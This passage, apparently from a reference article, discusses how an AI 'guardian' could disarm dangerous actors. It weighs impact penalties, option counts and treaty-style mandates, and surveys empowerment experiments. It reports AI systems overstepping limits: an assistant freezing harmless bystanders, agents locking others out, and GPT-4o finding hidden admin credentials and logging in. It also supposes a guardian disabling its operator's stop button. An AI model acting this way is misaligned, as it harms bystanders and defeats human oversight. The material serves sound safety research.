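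Fixing the list in advance goes further, because the guardian cannot add to it, but the list can go out of date. If the target switches to a toxin that isn't on the list, removing that toxin again incurs a penalty of 5, and a guardian with a heavy penalty may leave it alone. A list of options goes out of date more slowly than a list of actors. Smallpox will still be dangerous in ten years, whereas a militia may disband or make peace, and a list that still included it would leave its former members without protection.

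Steiner wanted rights that could never conflict, so that no judge would have to settle their boundaries after the event. The *Comments* reply that people should start with imperfect rules and refine them when real disputes arise, as courts do with precedents. A list of excluded options could work like that, provided that people revise it between operations and the guardian can't revise it during one. The list could start from legal definitions of weapons. But the revisers may have interests of their own, and those interests have more influence over the list when the guardian can't change it. Carter points out that Robert Nozick and Ronald Dworkin, despite their very different views, both built their theories of justice into their definitions of freedom, so neither could appeal to freedom to show what was wrong with the other's theory. Similarly, governments that disagree about what belongs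 on the list couldn't settle the matter by appealing to the list.

The third repair is to keep a minimum weight for everyone, including proven attackers. Even a weight of 0.1 restores the order of the three plans, with penalties of 0.5 for removing the equipment, 0.8 for closing the plant and 1.6 for destroying everything. The guardian then has a reason to choose the narrowest plan when nothing else is at stake, but it quickly gives up that plan when bystanders are affected. If removing the equipment also took one option from a bystander, its penalty would rise to 1.5, and the guardian would close the whole plant instead. If both of those plans took two options from bystanders, their penalties would be 2.5 and 2.8, and the guardian would destroy everything the target has, provided this did not affect bystanders.

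A minimum weight also reduces the incentive to mislabel, but only in proportion to its size. At a minimum of 0.1, seizing the villagers' bridge counts as a loss of 0.6, still less than the 2 points lost by waiting, so the guardian seizes it. The guardian would wait only if the minimum were above one third. But a high minimum brings back the original problem. At 0.5, closing an attacker's plant counts as a loss of 4, and a heavy penalty may again prevent it.

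Of the three, a fixed list of excluded options is the most effective, and it makes a minimum weight for actors unnecessary, since everyone keeps full weight for everything that isn't on the list. The penalty is 0 for removing the weapon equipment, 3 for closing the plant and 11 for destroying everything, whoever the target is. But the exclusion applies to everyone who holds a listed weapon. If each of the ten neighbours has one goal that depends on such a weapon for defence, the guardian can disarm all ten without a penalty and leave them open to the next attacker. It could also empty a police armoury without a penalty if the contents were on the list. The list determines what the guardian can remove without a penalty, but somebody still has to decide whose weapons it may remove, and on what evidence.

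## The view that disarmament needs rules and not an option count

Another view is that people must decide whose weapons a guardian may remove, because counting options can't settle the question, however carefully the designer weights them. They must write rules, as they already have in arms-control treaties, about what nobody may own, what counts as proof of a violation and what the guardian may do in response.

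### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, questioned whether limiting impact is the right aim in a comment that TurnTrout later quoted. He wrote that people want AI to help them out of a difficult situation, for example by designing and enforcing agreements to avoid technological risks, or by negotiating with other actors. An AI that did this well would change the world a great deal, but so would the disaster he considered most likely, in which AI speeds up change until people no longer understand what is happening and must rely on AI to get anywhere. He asked in what sense such disasters "involve higher objective impact than the intended behaviors".

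Suppose a guardian enforces a worldwide ban on nerve agents. If enforcement changes the world as much as the disaster would, any limit on impact strict enough to prevent the disaster also prevents enforcement.

Christiano allowed that people would need low objective impact in one situation, where they had the technology to transform the world quickly, had all decided not to use it, and worried mainly about doing so by accident. He thought this quite unlikely. Even then, somebody might have to enforce the decision against people who broke it, and a guardian with a strict limit on its impact would be badly suited to that.

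Turner replied that such limits would slow events down, because each AI could change the world only a limited amount, and that they might make it safe to ask an AI for technical answers. He later wrote, in a list of reasons for pessimism, that it isn't clear how impact measures help the world reach a good and stable future. An AI that only answers questions could still help draft a ban, but it couldn't enforce one.

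Christiano's objection gives a reason to look for something other than the size of a change when deciding what a guardian may do. He did not propose legal mandates, and his objection doesn't show that they would work.

### Shah's three-way conflict

Rohin Shah doubted that an impact measure could be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophe and still be useful.

Shah showed that a measure can easily have the first two properties without the third. His example was an AI whose utility can never exceed 1 and that receives a penalty of 2 for anything except doing nothing. The penalty involves no human values, and the AI will never cause a catastrophe because it will never act. Shah suspected that attainable utility preservation (AUP) might have a milder form of this problem. He wrote that an AI with the AUP penalty couldn't stop an asteroid that was about to wipe out humanity, even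 if it knew that people wanted it to.

He used the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, to argue that values matter. If people had cared enormously about no machine ever doing that, building AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even though its physical effects would have been just as small.

Shah said he had not proved his claim. Turner answered that researchers had struggled with impact measures partly because they believed such claims, and that failing to see a solution is different from showing that none exists. Shah then restated his claim as a challenge to anyone proposing a measure to explain how it avoids the conflict.

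### Two plants of the same size

In an invented test, another company has a vaccine plant the same size as the target's plant, and eight of that company's 16 goals depend on it. Closing either plant gives a goal side effect score of 8 and cuts the owner's power from 4 bits to 3, so neither figure helps the guardian decide which plant to close.

A supporter of adding everyone's options together would object that this leaves out the neighbours. Net counting includes them, and it gets this case right. The penalty is 8 − 60p for closing the weapons plant, where p is the probability of an attack, and 8 for closing the vaccine plant.

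But suppose the vaccine company is bidding for contracts that ten small rivals now hold. Each rival has 8 options and will be left with 2 if the bid succeeds, which also has probability p. Patients will get the same vaccines either way. Closing the vaccine plant then also has a net charge of 8 − 60p. At a probability of 50%, both charges are −22, so the guardian has as much reason to close one plant as the other. The inequality-averse measure doesn't help, because its break-even is 1.67% in both cases.

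Most people would say that the neighbours have a right not to be poisoned, but that the small firms have no right to keep their contracts. One could reply that poisoning is much worse than losing business, and that a realistic attack would leave its victims with no options at all. Killing all ten neighbours would remove 80 options, but a bid that ruined 14 rivals would remove 84 and, on the common view, violate no one's rights.

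Turner thought that AUP could indirectly reflect some human judgement. Operators who dislike an action are more likely to switch the AI off, which reduces what it can attain and so raises the penalty. Suppose closing the vaccine plant would give the guardian a 50% chance of being switched off, after which it could attain nothing. All its attainable utilities would halve, giving a scaled penalty of 0.5. The penalty for closing the weapons plant would be 0 if the operators approved and the closure didn't otherwise affect the guardian's abilities. This separates the two plants, but as Shah pointed out, the more AUP relies on approval, the less independent of human values it is. The method also works only if the guardian expects the operators to find out.

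### What a mandate contains

A mandate uses human judgement openly. Some authority tells the guardian which capacities nobody may have, what evidence it needs before it acts, and which means it may use. If the mandate covers only nerve agents, the guardian has no authority over the vaccine plant, even if the company ruins many rivals.

A mandate also makes the guardian less likely to learn human values wrongly, because people write the values down, though the guardian can still misread the text.

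With rules, owners also know how to avoid being disarmed. Under net counting, an owner with a 10% risk of attacking keeps the plant while there are ten neighbours. If ten more move in, the break-even risk falls from 13.3% to 6.7% and the guardian closes the plant, even though the owner hasn't changed anything. Under a published ban on equipment for filling shells with nerve agent, an owner can avoid closure by not having that equipment.

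The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees and publishes, is a working example of such rules. Each member state promises never to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any that it has.

States first provide the evidence themselves, by declaring their weapons and production plants within 30 days of joining. Inspectors then check the declarations on site. If one state doubts another's compliance, under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* the two should, whenever possible, first try to resolve the doubt by exchanging information. They can still request a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of one state prompted by another's suspicions.

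Evidence of an attack is different from evidence about who carried it out. As the International Peace Institute (2017) explained, an OPCW investigation under Article IX examines whether a particular state used a chemical weapon, while one under Article X, which covers help for states under attack, need not identify the attackers. The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria had no mandate at that time to attribute responsibility. A guardian's mandate needs the same distinction, because proof that somebody released nerve agent in a town doesn't show which militia to disarm.

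Disarmament is mainly carried out by owners destroying their own weapons. The original member states had to start within two years of the treaty taking effect and finish within ten, giving the highest priority to people's safety and to protecting the environment. These duties do not permit a neighbouring state, or its AI, to blow up a member's stockpile.

### The general purpose criterion

The negotiators could not simply ban dangerous chemicals. According to the OPCW's 2000 fact sheet *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, armies used chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as weapons in the First World War, and all three are also key ingredients in commercial products.

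Their solution is known as the general purpose criterion. In the OPCW's text of Article II, toxic chemicals and their precursors (the substances that react to make them) count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The treaty lists four permitted purposes:

- peaceful uses, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
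- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that don't rely on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including riot control

The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a 2018 blog post, points out that this makes prohibition the default. An owner of a toxic chemical needs a permitted purpose, and the kind and amount of the chemical must fit that purpose. Inspectors can check the amount by weighing the stockpile, even though they cannot see the owner's purpose.

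Suppose a fertiliser line uses 50 tonnes of a precursor a year. An owner who stores 50 tonnes for it has done nothing wrong. An owner who stores 500 tonnes for the same stated purpose owes an explanation, because the quantity doesn't fit that purpose. The same test lets the vaccine plant keep a small amount of a toxin for medical research, but not a tank of it.

As discussed earlier, lists of physical things are preferable to vague purposes for defining excluded options. The general purpose criterion does depend on purpose, but it is harder to interpret too broadly because the treaty names the permitted purposes and ties each to an amount.

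Lists still help inspectors decide where to look. The Convention has three schedules of chemicals for this, but its annex states that they do not define chemical weapons. An unlisted chemical, even one not yet invented, is therefore still a weapon if somebody makes it to use as one. This matters because lists change slowly. When an attacker used the nerve agent Novichok in Britain in March 2018, it was not on the schedules, but it was already a chemical weapon under the criterion. The resulting additions to Schedule 1 took effect in June 2020.

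The rules for factories make fewer distinctions. A weapons production facility includes equipment for the final stage of making certain agents, equipment for filling munitions, and any building that houses either kind. The rules exempt plants that can make less than one tonne of those agents a year. They also exempt plants where such a chemical is an unavoidable by-product making up no more than 3% of output, if the plant is open to inspection.

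If the target's reactor vessels have made nerve agent as well as fertiliser, the treaty requires their destruction too, and the target loses all eight options instead of five. The rule can therefore take more from an owner than preventing an attack would require. Under Article V, in the copy published by the Federation of American Scientists, a state may ask to use such a plant for permitted purposes "in exceptional cases of compelling need".

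### Where rules leave gaps

Chlorine shows that a clear rule can be hard to enforce. Releasing it to kill people is prohibited, but it is not on the schedules, and the world produced more than 55 million tonnes a year when The Trench wrote about it. The Trench considers such volumes impossible to inspect. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* acknowledges recent chlorine attacks and suggests export controls, reporting requirements and better security for chemicals vulnerable to diversion.

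An inspector also cannot detect a small diversion from quantities. If an attack needs two tonnes of the precursor and the fertiliser line uses 50, the stockpile looks right until the attacker takes 4% of it. Those two tonnes are a weapon under the treaty as soon as the owner intends them for one, but an inspector cannot know the owner's intent. A rule about which AI systems people may build would have a similar difficulty, since a developer can use the same chips to train a model that designs vaccines or one that designs pathogens.

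States can also disagree about what the rules mean. The Trench reports that Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the general purpose criterion, which affects its position on chlorine. Some definitions took years to settle. In 2000, the OPCW still had no agreed guidelines for deciding when a pre-1946 shell had deteriorated too far to be usable.

The worst gap for a guardian is a threat that its mandate doesn't cover. Suppose the mandate covers nerve agents and the target starts growing a pathogen. A guardian that may do only what its mandate allows will fail to stop the attack, just as it might under a full penalty for disarmament. Its operators could close the gap by adding a clause covering "any capacity for mass killing", but the guardian must then judge for itself which capacities qualify. An overcautious guardian might include the vaccine plant, since its equipment can grow pathogens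 too.

An emergency procedure is a better compromise. The guardian could report the pathogen to a named group of people who can extend the mandate within hours, and until then take only steps that it can undo, such as delaying a shipment. This takes time, and it won't help if the attack is minutes away. In most other cases, it lets people decide on new targets.

### Choosing among lawful means

A mandate often allows several methods, and an option count is useful for choosing between them. In another invented case, the guardian has proof that the target has filling equipment, and its mandate requires it to either remove the equipment or close the plant, under supervision in both cases. Secret sabotage is also possible, but the mandate forbids it. Supervised removal closes a road and takes away one option from a bystander, while closing the plant takes away two from nearby farmers.

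| Method | Allowed by the mandate | Options the target loses | Options bystanders lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sabotage of the equipment | No | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Supervised removal of the equipment | Yes | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Supervised closure of the plant | Yes | 8 | 2 | 10 |

A guardian that relied on the count alone would choose sabotage. With the mandate, it removes the equipment under supervision. This eliminates one more option than sabotage would, but other people can check what the guardian took and the target can contest it. The guardian still needs the count, because the mandate alone would not require it to leave the fertiliser line running. But if the guardian can leave lawful disarmament undone because the count is too high, the count again becomes a veto over the decision of whoever wrote the mandate.

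A count can also help identify a badly written rule. If a mandate repeatedly requires the guardian to close plants, with a penalty of 10, when removing equipment would have carried a penalty of 6, that is a reason to revise it. But if a government bans vaccine production to help a favoured company, the count won't reveal the problem, because closing the vaccine plant removes eight options, the same number the target loses when the guardian closes its weapons plant.

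### Scoring functions that can contain values

Some designers might prefer to put legal and ethical judgements into the penalty itself. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a method that would allow this. They keep the structure of AUP but replace its attainable-utility values with scores from any set of overseers:

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

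Here qᵢ is overseer i's score for action a in state s, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple safety test or anything else that produces a number. The AI picks the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is its own score for the action. After each action the method adjusts λ:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

The loss ℓ measures how bad the result was, α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The AI becomes more cautious after a violation and less cautious after a harmless action.

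Overman and Bayati tried the method on text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which people have labelled 13 kinds of ethical violation. Five small language models scored each action, one each for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, with a target of 15%, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7% and the average reward hardly changed (55.5, compared with 54.0). With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward fell to 39.5.

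Overman and Bayati gave the overseers their ethical views. They also used ethical labels to choose the baseline (the action with the fewest violations) and to measure loss. The formula would work equally well with an overseer that objected to vaccines, and the guarantee that the long-run average loss stays close to α or below it applies to whatever loss the designer picks. For a guardian, somebody would still have to decide which closures count as violations.

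Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it can treat lawful and unlawful actions the same even when the overseer judges them correctly. Suppose an overseer rates how lawful each action is from 0 to 10, giving waiting a 5, closing the weapons plant under a mandate a 9, and closing the vaccine plant a 1. Both closures differ from waiting by 4, so they get the same penalty. The designer could fix this by having the overseer score only how unlawful an action is. Waiting and the lawful closure would then both score 0, and only closing the vaccine plant would be penalized.

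The guarantee also assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss, but waiting can cause one when an attack is coming. It limits only an average, so at α = 5% a guardian could wrongfully close about 50 plants in 1,000 decisions and still meet its target. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes and regard it as a complement to monitoring individual actions. A guardian's mandate would have to apply to each closure separately.

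## Whether an AI can restrain one agent and keep others' options intact: the experiments

Overman and Bayati's overseers taught an AI to restrain its own actions. A guardian also has to restrain someone else, and it might take far more than the weapon from the target or restrain people who are just in its way. Researchers have studied parts of this problem in small simulated worlds, though mostly without a dangerous agent.

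### Caring about the agents who come next

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, trained gridworld agents whose reward depends partly on how they leave the world for others. The AI acts first, and the other agents follow, each with a fixed way of behaving. At every step the AI receives its own reward, multiplied by a weight α₁. When it finishes, it also receives α₂ · F, where F measures how well the others can expect to do from there. (A discount factor also applies.) There are three versions of F:

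F_average = Σ P(V) · V(end)

F_worst = the lowest V(end)

F_loss = Σ P(V) · min(V(end), V(start))

Each V is a value function, which gives the reward some agent can expect from a given state, and P(V) is the probability the AI assigns to V. The average and worst-case versions reward the AI for helping others as well as for not harming them. The loss-only version gives no credit for leaving anyone better off than at the start.

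One experiment compares the three rewards. Six agents, including the AI, enter a grid from different places to play with a doll. With the average reward, the AI leaves the doll close to most of the agents. With the worst-case reward, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. With the loss-only reward, it puts the doll back where it was, because moving it would leave one of the six worse off.

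The choice matters more if the AI is a guardian. In the running example, suppose V is each party's expected number of options, and the target and its ten neighbours are equally probable. The table gives the risk of attack above which each reward favours disarmament.

| Reward | Closing the plant (16 goals to 8) | Leaving the target with one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.3% | 25% |
| Worst case | any risk | never |
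| Loss-only | 13.3% | 25% |

The average and loss-only rewards agree here because nobody ends up with more options than they started with. The worst-case reward depends only on whoever has the fewest options. If the guardian waits, each neighbour can expect 8 − 6p goals, so under this reward any risk justifies closing the plant. The reward also gives the guardian no reason to prefer the narrower plan of removing only the weapon equipment. That plan would leave the target with 11 goals instead of 8, but the worst-off party has 8 either way.

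In the conference version, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) added a kitchen test that supports measuring other agents' abilities as well as the AI's own. Cooking contaminates the kitchen, and the next cook has an allergy. When the AI considered only its own abilities, it spent one extra step cleaning, and the allergic cook still couldn't work. When it considered the cook's abilities, it spent two extra steps disinfecting the kitchen, which let the cook finish without delay.

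### Sharing one key

In another experiment in the 2021 version, two agents act at the same time. Both must use a factory with only one key, and each loses a point per step. The second agent follows a fixed routine, while the AI learns its behavior under different weights on the second agent's reward.

| Weight on the second agent | AI's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
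| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest weights, the AI leaves with the key and the other agent can't finish its task. Returning the key would lose the AI one point and spare the other agent a loss of 90, so any weight above 1/90 is enough to make the AI return it. Above a weight of 1, the AI lets the other agent use the key first, which loses the AI 8 points and spares the other agent a loss of 8.

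This is encouraging for bystanders whom a guardian can easily avoid harming, because even a tiny weight protects them. It also shows the danger of giving an actor's losses no weight. At a weight of zero, the AI locked out the second agent to save a single step, even though it was not trying to restrain that agent.

An AI may preserve every bystander's options only when the weight α₂ is large. In another test, the AI must leave the key to a mail room in one of three places, and five other agents have access to different parts of the building. With α₂ at 1, the AI leaves the key in the nearest room, which two of the five can enter. At 5, it chooses a room open to four of them. It walks to the common area, which all five can use, only when α₂ is 25. The AI considers each of the five equally likely to need the key, so when α₂ is 5, the last agent's access is worth only one step of walking (5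 × 0.2).

### A fence that blocks one agent to protect another

The experiment in *Be Considerate* closest to disarmament involves a garden. The AI and two other agents each have to walk from a starting point to an exit. One of the other agents, the gardener, owns a garden on the shortest route and loses 20 points when someone walks through it. The other, the walker, only wants to reach the exit. The AI assigns a weight of 1 each to its own reward and the walker's.

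When the gardener's weight is 0, the AI walks through the garden. When the weight is 1, it goes around. When the weight is 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, which makes the walker take the longer route too.

The fence is worth building when the gardener's weighted loss exceeds the cost of the fence plus the walker's extra steps. If the walker is the only one who would still cross the garden, the AI should build the fence when

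20w > 50 + d

where w is the gardener's weight and d is the number of extra steps the walker must take. At a weight of 1, the fence costs more than the damage it prevents. At 10, it prevents a weighted loss of 200.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues therefore show that an AI can learn to restrict one agent to protect another while still counting what the restricted agent loses. The fence is a fairly narrow restriction, since the walker can still reach the exit. But the walker isn't dangerous and only has to take a few extra steps. The AI knows that the walker will cross the garden, whereas a guardian has to judge whether an attack is coming. The AI also has no harsher option, such as locking the walker up, so the experiment can't show whether it would choose the mildest plan that works.

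The AI builds the fence because its weights favour the gardener, since the walker's route and the damage are the same at every weight. A designer who sets a guardian's weights by hand can make it protect almost anyone from almost anything. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately set the weights to diminish other agents' wellbeing or agency.

They also suggest, but don't test, that the AI could give a negative weight to one option, such as a deer's option of eating the vegetables, which the AI might prevent with a fence. Here the restriction does follow from a judgement about what is harmful, although a negative weight can also draw a guardian away from its task, as in the earlier rifle example.

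Adding the reward for others only when the AI finishes creates another problem. If the others will do badly, the AI may avoid finishing so that it never receives the penalty. A guardian with this reward might never finish disarming an actor. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal AI always finishes if it can, every step gives it negative reward and there is no discounting. A guardian that earns reward for each peaceful day would not meet the condition that every step gives negative reward.

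### An assistant that freezes a bystander

In the garden, the AI restricts somebody because the designer wants to protect a third party. Yang and colleagues asked whether an AI would restrict a bystander when nobody wants it to. Their simulations contain a user, an assistant that learns to help the user, and a bystander with their own goals.

They measure each person's effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between the person's next few actions and the state that results. It is zero if the same thing happens whatever the person does. J is the discounted total of this quantity over an episode. A bystander's disempowerment is then

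D = J(bystander, with a reference assistant) − J(bystander, with the trained assistant)

and the assistant disempowers the bystander when D is above zero. The reference assistant acts at random.

Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on a 5×5 grid, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

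| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Freezing, though temporary, is the closest these tests come to taking away someone's capacity. The assistant that inferred the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant already assumed that the bystander moved randomly when it calculated the user's empowerment, which may have removed its reason to freeze anyone. Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

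The difference between 27% and 96% is discouraging for anyone who hopes a capable guardian will use coercive tools only on dangerous people. Under one objective, the assistant regularly froze the bystander because it was convenient, even though the bystander was harmless and the assistant had no instruction to restrain anyone. The large effect of changing the objective while keeping the tools identical is more encouraging. The percentages count layouts and don't measure how much the bystanders lost in them.

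Some of the disempowerment came from the assistant's inaction. In one layout, the bystander starts behind a box in a corner, and the assistant never moves the box because the user has no use for that corner. The bystander has no fewer options than if the assistant had done nothing, but the assistant still scores badly because it is compared with a reference assistant that moves boxes at random and would sometimes have let the bystander out. A guardian that ignored an approaching attack could also score badly on this measure, but only if the reference assistant sometimes stopped attacks by accident.

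The measure would need to change before it could account for a real threat. To estimate a person's empowerment, Yang and colleagues fix the person's first action and then have everyone move at random for the remaining two steps. An attacker heading for a victim's door would therefore look no more dangerous than someone wandering about, and the estimate would leave out any attack more than three steps away.

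Disempowerment also measures loss, not wrongdoing. Yang and colleagues prove that an assistant disempowers the bystander if η · δ > ε. Here η is how much more often the assistant takes actions that help the user and hurt the bystander than the reference does, δ is the smallest loss each such action causes the bystander, and ε is the most the bystander gains in other ways. The same inequality describes a successful disarmament if the bystander is a militia and the users are its intended victims.

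### Giving the bystander a share of the objective

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment too. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, where an agent must pick up a key before its goal counts. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. When it maximized the sum of both people's empowerment instead, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and showed no significant change in the rest. Across the 106 layouts, the bystander's reward rose and the user's fell.

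An AI can learn to leave a bystander more control without being told what the bystander wants. But it produced no clear improvement in nearly half of the layouts, even though it had only one bystander to consider and nobody to restrain. Yang and colleagues add that an assistant with several bystanders would have to know what actions each could take, which may be unrealistic.

Their objective is close to the plain sum of bits discussed earlier, since it adds two people's empowerment with equal weights. A guardian with this objective would disarm a target whenever the neighbours stood to lose more empowerment than the target did. The experiment does not test whether the guardian would go on to restrict the target in other ways.

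### Game companions and their enemies

Dangerous agents do appear in older work on computer games. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed a computer-controlled companion for a dungeon game. It chooses the action with the highest value of

0.5 · player's empowerment + 0.2 · companion's empowerment + 0.3 · transfer empowerment

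Empowerment here is the most influence a character could have over its own future perceptions. Transfer empowerment is the companion's influence on what the player will perceive, and it keeps the companion close enough to be useful.

In the first scenario, an enemy is about to shoot the player. The companion kills the enemy as long as the player's weight is above zero, whatever the other two weights are, and even when the enemy is no threat to the companion. The companion has no rule that makes it fight. It acts to keep the player alive because a dead player has no empowerment.

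The formula leaves out the enemy's empowerment, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. The companion predicts what enemies will do but ignores what they lose, so it has no reason to spare an enemy even when blocking the shot would protect the player just as well. That is fine in a dungeon game, but the experiment shows only the easier half of a guardian's job because its world contains no bystanders or harmless owners of weapons.

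The companion looked only two moves ahead, and it originally ignored injuries unless it could foresee the player's death within those moves. A player with more than two health points could therefore be shot without any loss of measured empowerment. Guckelsberger and colleagues changed the calculation so that a character's actions fail more often as its health falls. At half health, for example, an action works half as often. The companion then protected the player from injury too. A guardian that looks only a few moves ahead would need some similar warning sign to act before an attack.

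The companion also treated the player as a threat and tended to move out of the player's line of fire, because it considered every move the player could make, including shooting the companion. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this with a "trust" rule, which makes the companion ignore moves by the player that would probably kill it. The rule doesn't cover enemies. This is a small example of the problem with judging people by their capacity, since the player and the enemy both had guns and the designers had to tell the companion which one was the friend.

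In a later game experiment, *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) reversed the sign on the player's empowerment. It gave a computer-controlled adversary a weight of +0.5 on its own empowerment and −0.5 on the player's. This produced adversarial behaviour that adapted to different levels and abilities without any change to the rule. The experiment had only one adversary and one player, so it can't show how such an objective would affect anyone else. But the objective gives the AI a reason to keep weakening its opponent, even a harmless one, for as long as the opponent has any influence left.

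A gentler approach rewards defenders only for what the protected agent can do. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) used a game of tag in which adversaries had learned to chase a leader together. They then added agents whose reward was an estimate of how much choice the leader had, and these agents learned to defend the leader actively. The researchers suggest that this reward works well because it gives constant feedback, whereas a capture penalty gives feedback only when the leader is caught. As in the dungeon, the reward gives no weight to the adversaries' choices, and the game has no other agents who could be affected.

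### A test that combines the pieces

No published experiment appears to have an AI under an impact penalty disarm a hostile agent among bystanders whom the operation could harm. In one task in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), an agent must remove patterns from a grid under a penalty for side effects, but the patterns are not agents and have no options to lose. The penalty made the agent more destructive towards patterns that keep changing on their own, because wiping out new patterns brought the grid closer to its starting state.

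The following design is original to this reference. It uses the numbers from the running example, so each guardian's choice can be predicted with simple arithmetic. The guardian can wait, report its suspicions to an inspector who arrives later, remove the weapon equipment, close the plant, or wall the target in, leaving it only one goal.

Researchers would train guardians with six objectives: no penalty, a charge for caused losses, the inequality-averse measure of power, zero weight on weapon uses, zero weight on the target, and a mandate that uses an option count to choose among lawful plans. A guardian under the inequality-averse measure should remove the equipment at a 3% risk of attack, for instance, while one that nets gains against losses with equal weights should wait until the risk passes 8.3%. The experiment becomes informative where trained guardians depart from this arithmetic,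 or where the layout includes one of these complications:

- The guardian receives a risk estimate of 50% when the true risk is 3%.
- The quickest route to the plant destroys a footbridge that one neighbour needs for two goals.
- One neighbour owns the same kind of weapon equipment for defence.
- A lawful competitor, like the vaccine company described earlier, may leave the neighbours with as few options as an attack would.
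- The target has a weapon that the mandate doesn't mention.
- An operator can press a button to stop the guardian halfway.

A program separate from the guardian should work out which goals each agent can still reach. It should run every layout twice with the same random events, once with the guardian and once without, so that researchers can tell the guardian's damage from the attacker's. It should report the losses of the target, the neighbours and the harmless company separately, because the views disagree about how to add them up and a single total would assume that one view is right.

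| View | Results in its favour | Results against it |
|---|---|---|
| Charge disarmament in full | Exaggerated estimates lead the other guardians to disarm many harmless owners, while reports to the inspector stop most attacks | Most attacks succeed before the inspector arrives |
| Add everyone's options together | The guardian removes only the equipment, avoids the footbridge, and does more good than harm when the estimates are wrong | It closes the lawful company's plant, or disarms many harmless owners over tiny risks |
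| Give dangerous options no weight | The guardian takes the weapon equipment and little else | It takes the neighbour's defensive equipment, or destroys the footbridge after classing it as part of the weapon |
| Use rules | Only the guardian with a mandate stops the attacker and leaves the lawful company alone | The weapon missing from the mandate gets through, and emergency requests to extend the mandate come too late |

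It would be particularly useful to compare a guardian that puts zero weight on weapon uses with one that puts zero weight on the target. If both take only the equipment, discounting an actor's losses is less dangerous than the arithmetic suggests. If the second also walls the target in because that takes fewer steps, the danger is real. If a guardian disables the operator's button before disarming anyone, that would count heavily against its objective, even if it stopped every attack.

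The test would need more layouts for each set of abilities than Yang and colleagues used. If a guardian seizes a harmless owner's plant in one layout out of 200, a test with 100 layouts has a 61% chance of missing the problem. About 600 layouts would give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Yang and colleagues report that training for one objective in one layout takes about three minutes on a single graphics card. At that speed, training for six objectives in 600 layouts would take about seven and a half days, though a larger grid with ten neighbours would be slower.

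Even a clean result might not carry over to real targets, because the simulated neighbours and target would follow fixed routines, whereas a real target would learn to hide its equipment or to look like the lawful company. No simulation could establish that the neighbours have a right to their safety and the small firms have no right to their contracts, since the designers put that judgement into the mandate before the test begins.

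### Measuring options outside small grids

A guardian that works with language, websites and software can't list every state an agent could reach, as a program can in a small grid. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a way to estimate empowerment from records of what an agent observed and did.

Their method, called EELMA, trains two scores on these records. One rates how well a later observation fits the agent's present observation and action together, and the other rates how well it fits the present observation alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives roughly

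log [P(later observation | present observation, action) / P(later observation | present observation)]

and the average of this quantity is the estimated empowerment. If typing a password made an administrator's page eight times as likely to appear later, for example, that page would contribute log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

In text versions of a gridworld and a disk puzzle, where the researchers could calculate the true values, the estimates ranked states in much the same order as the true values (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94). The method also worked when the wording of the gridworld's descriptions varied, with a typical error of 0.048 bits, compared with 0.302 bits for a method that counts each distinct sentence as a separate state.

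The result most relevant to a guardian comes from a simulated shop website, where Song and colleagues hid the administrator's username and password on one page. The language model GPT-4o, with a one-step memory, found them and logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, while failed attempts averaged −0.094. The researchers had not specified in the method that logging in mattered. A monitor based on this method might detect when a guardian gains access that it doesn't need for its task, which is close to what Turner wanted attainable utility preservation to penalize.

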